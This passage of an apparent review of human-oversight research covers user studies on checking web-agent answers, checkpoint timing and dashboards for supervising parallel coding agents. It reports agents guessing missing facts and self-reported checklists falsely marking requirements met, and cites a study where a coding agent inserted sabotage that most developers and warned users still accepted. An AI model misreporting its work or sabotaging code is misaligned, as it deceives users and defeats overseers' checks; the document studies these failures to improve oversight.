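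Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined whether the agent's work was correct. Their first study has the same three tasks as the usability test and quotes the same remarks, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same sessions. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent did not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna recipes also failed.

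The record of the agent's actions contained many of the clues, but it was long and repetitive. Some users checked it only when the final answer seemed odd, so a guessed ticket price did not prompt them to look. Others noticed a problem but carried on, including one who saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

In a second study, the researchers prepared three summaries of finished tasks by hand, as in other Wizard of Oz tests, and tested them on 12 people.

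| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it showed | The agent's steps in order | An explanation with links to the evidence | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each design was tested with different questions, so some of these differences may be due to the difficulty of the questions. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method looked sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step, and a flowchart draws attention to the plan. The list of assumptions instead showed users where the agent had made a choice for them.

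The researchers then combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the original display and half with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of this table are inferred from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Original display | New display |
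|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because there were two fewer false alarms (reports of an error where there was none). People found the same number of errors as before. They found them faster, but they were also more confident in their judgement when they missed one.

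The checklist probably contributed to this false confidence. It was based on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. A better checklist would tick an item only after a check that didn't rely on the agent's account, such as a second search of the website, had confirmed it.

The experiment had only 24 wrong answers for each display, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use a browser, and many of them redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. The agent in the last study ran on GPT-5, and an agent using a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But users might then check its work less often, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

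This is an awkward result for user-centred design, because the team had followed much of the method. They watched people work, tried several designs, kept the most successful features and tested again. The resulting display was faster and people found it easier to navigate, but it did not help them find more errors. Measuring the errors found was still valuable, because satisfaction and speed alone would have made the new display look like a clear success.

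### When to check an agent's work

Zhou and colleagues asked when users should check an agent's work on a long task. Eight people first used existing agents for jobs such as planning a trip. Most disliked waiting until the end, because they then had to search the whole history for the first mistake. They typically checked the result, looked for the faulty step, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it.

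The researchers used this pattern to calculate which checkpoints minimise the expected total time. The calculation is based on the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check, to find an error and to redo a step.

Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 10, checking after step 4 wastes time. Mistakes are likely even with a fairly reliable agent, since one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

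In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. As expected from the calculation, the checks saved about 29% of the time for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors. Most participants (81%) preferred having the checks.

The same percentage agreed that the checks reduced errors, but this measures users' opinions rather than how many errors they detected. The calculation in effect assumes that a check reveals whether the work so far is correct, but in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed almost half of the wrong answers even after several minutes of checking. If a user approves a faulty step at a checkpoint, the agent builds on it, and the user may have less reason to look at that step again.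 Shorter stretches of work should be easier to check, but researchers would have to count the missed errors to find out how much easier.

### Supervising several coding agents

Programmers increasingly run several coding agents at once, so their job resembles supervising several drones. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) makes this connection explicitly, using Sheridan's account of supervisory control as the starting point for its study. Experienced developers each brought a real coding task to a 40-minute session.

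Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most often three at a time. The developers missed when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which window belonged to which task. Like the drone operators who used dry-erase pens, they had devised workarounds, including written logs and home-made dashboards. Long and colleagues identified five practices: planning the work, isolating tasks that might conflict, keeping logs, observing progress, and deciding which agent to attend to first.

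ParallelPilot is a tool with a planning screen, automatic logs and a dashboard. In an experiment, 16 developers used it on one small software project and an ordinary coding assistant on another. They had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on each project.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
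| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Success in redirecting agents, as rated by users (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first four differences are statistically significant, and the last two are not. Long and colleagues suggest that users can know an agent's progress without knowing enough about its code to steer it. The dashboard showed users which agent needed their attention, but they still had to understand what the agent had done before they could redirect it.

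Some of the gain may have come from advice rather than the tool's screens. Participants watched a video about the five practices before using the tool, and six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned without it. This carryover would have reduced the measured difference, but it also means a short lesson in planning might provide part of the benefit at much lower cost.

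The more important limitation is that participants did not have to review the code. The researchers confirmed that the changes existed but did not measure how many errors the developers caught. One of the two participants who did not prefer the tool worried about losing control and admitted to "not thinking as hard".

Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. If a dashboard lets each developer supervise one more agent, but the developer has no more time to review code, more malicious code could get through.

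Other projects have not answered this question either. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents an open-source interface for long-running agents, describes its user study as small and rather homogeneous, and leaves tests of live human steering to future work. Researchers could adapt the ParallelPilot experiment quite easily by planting a few errors in the agents' code, requiring developers to review it, and counting the errors they find with each interface. They would also need to record how often developers reject good code.
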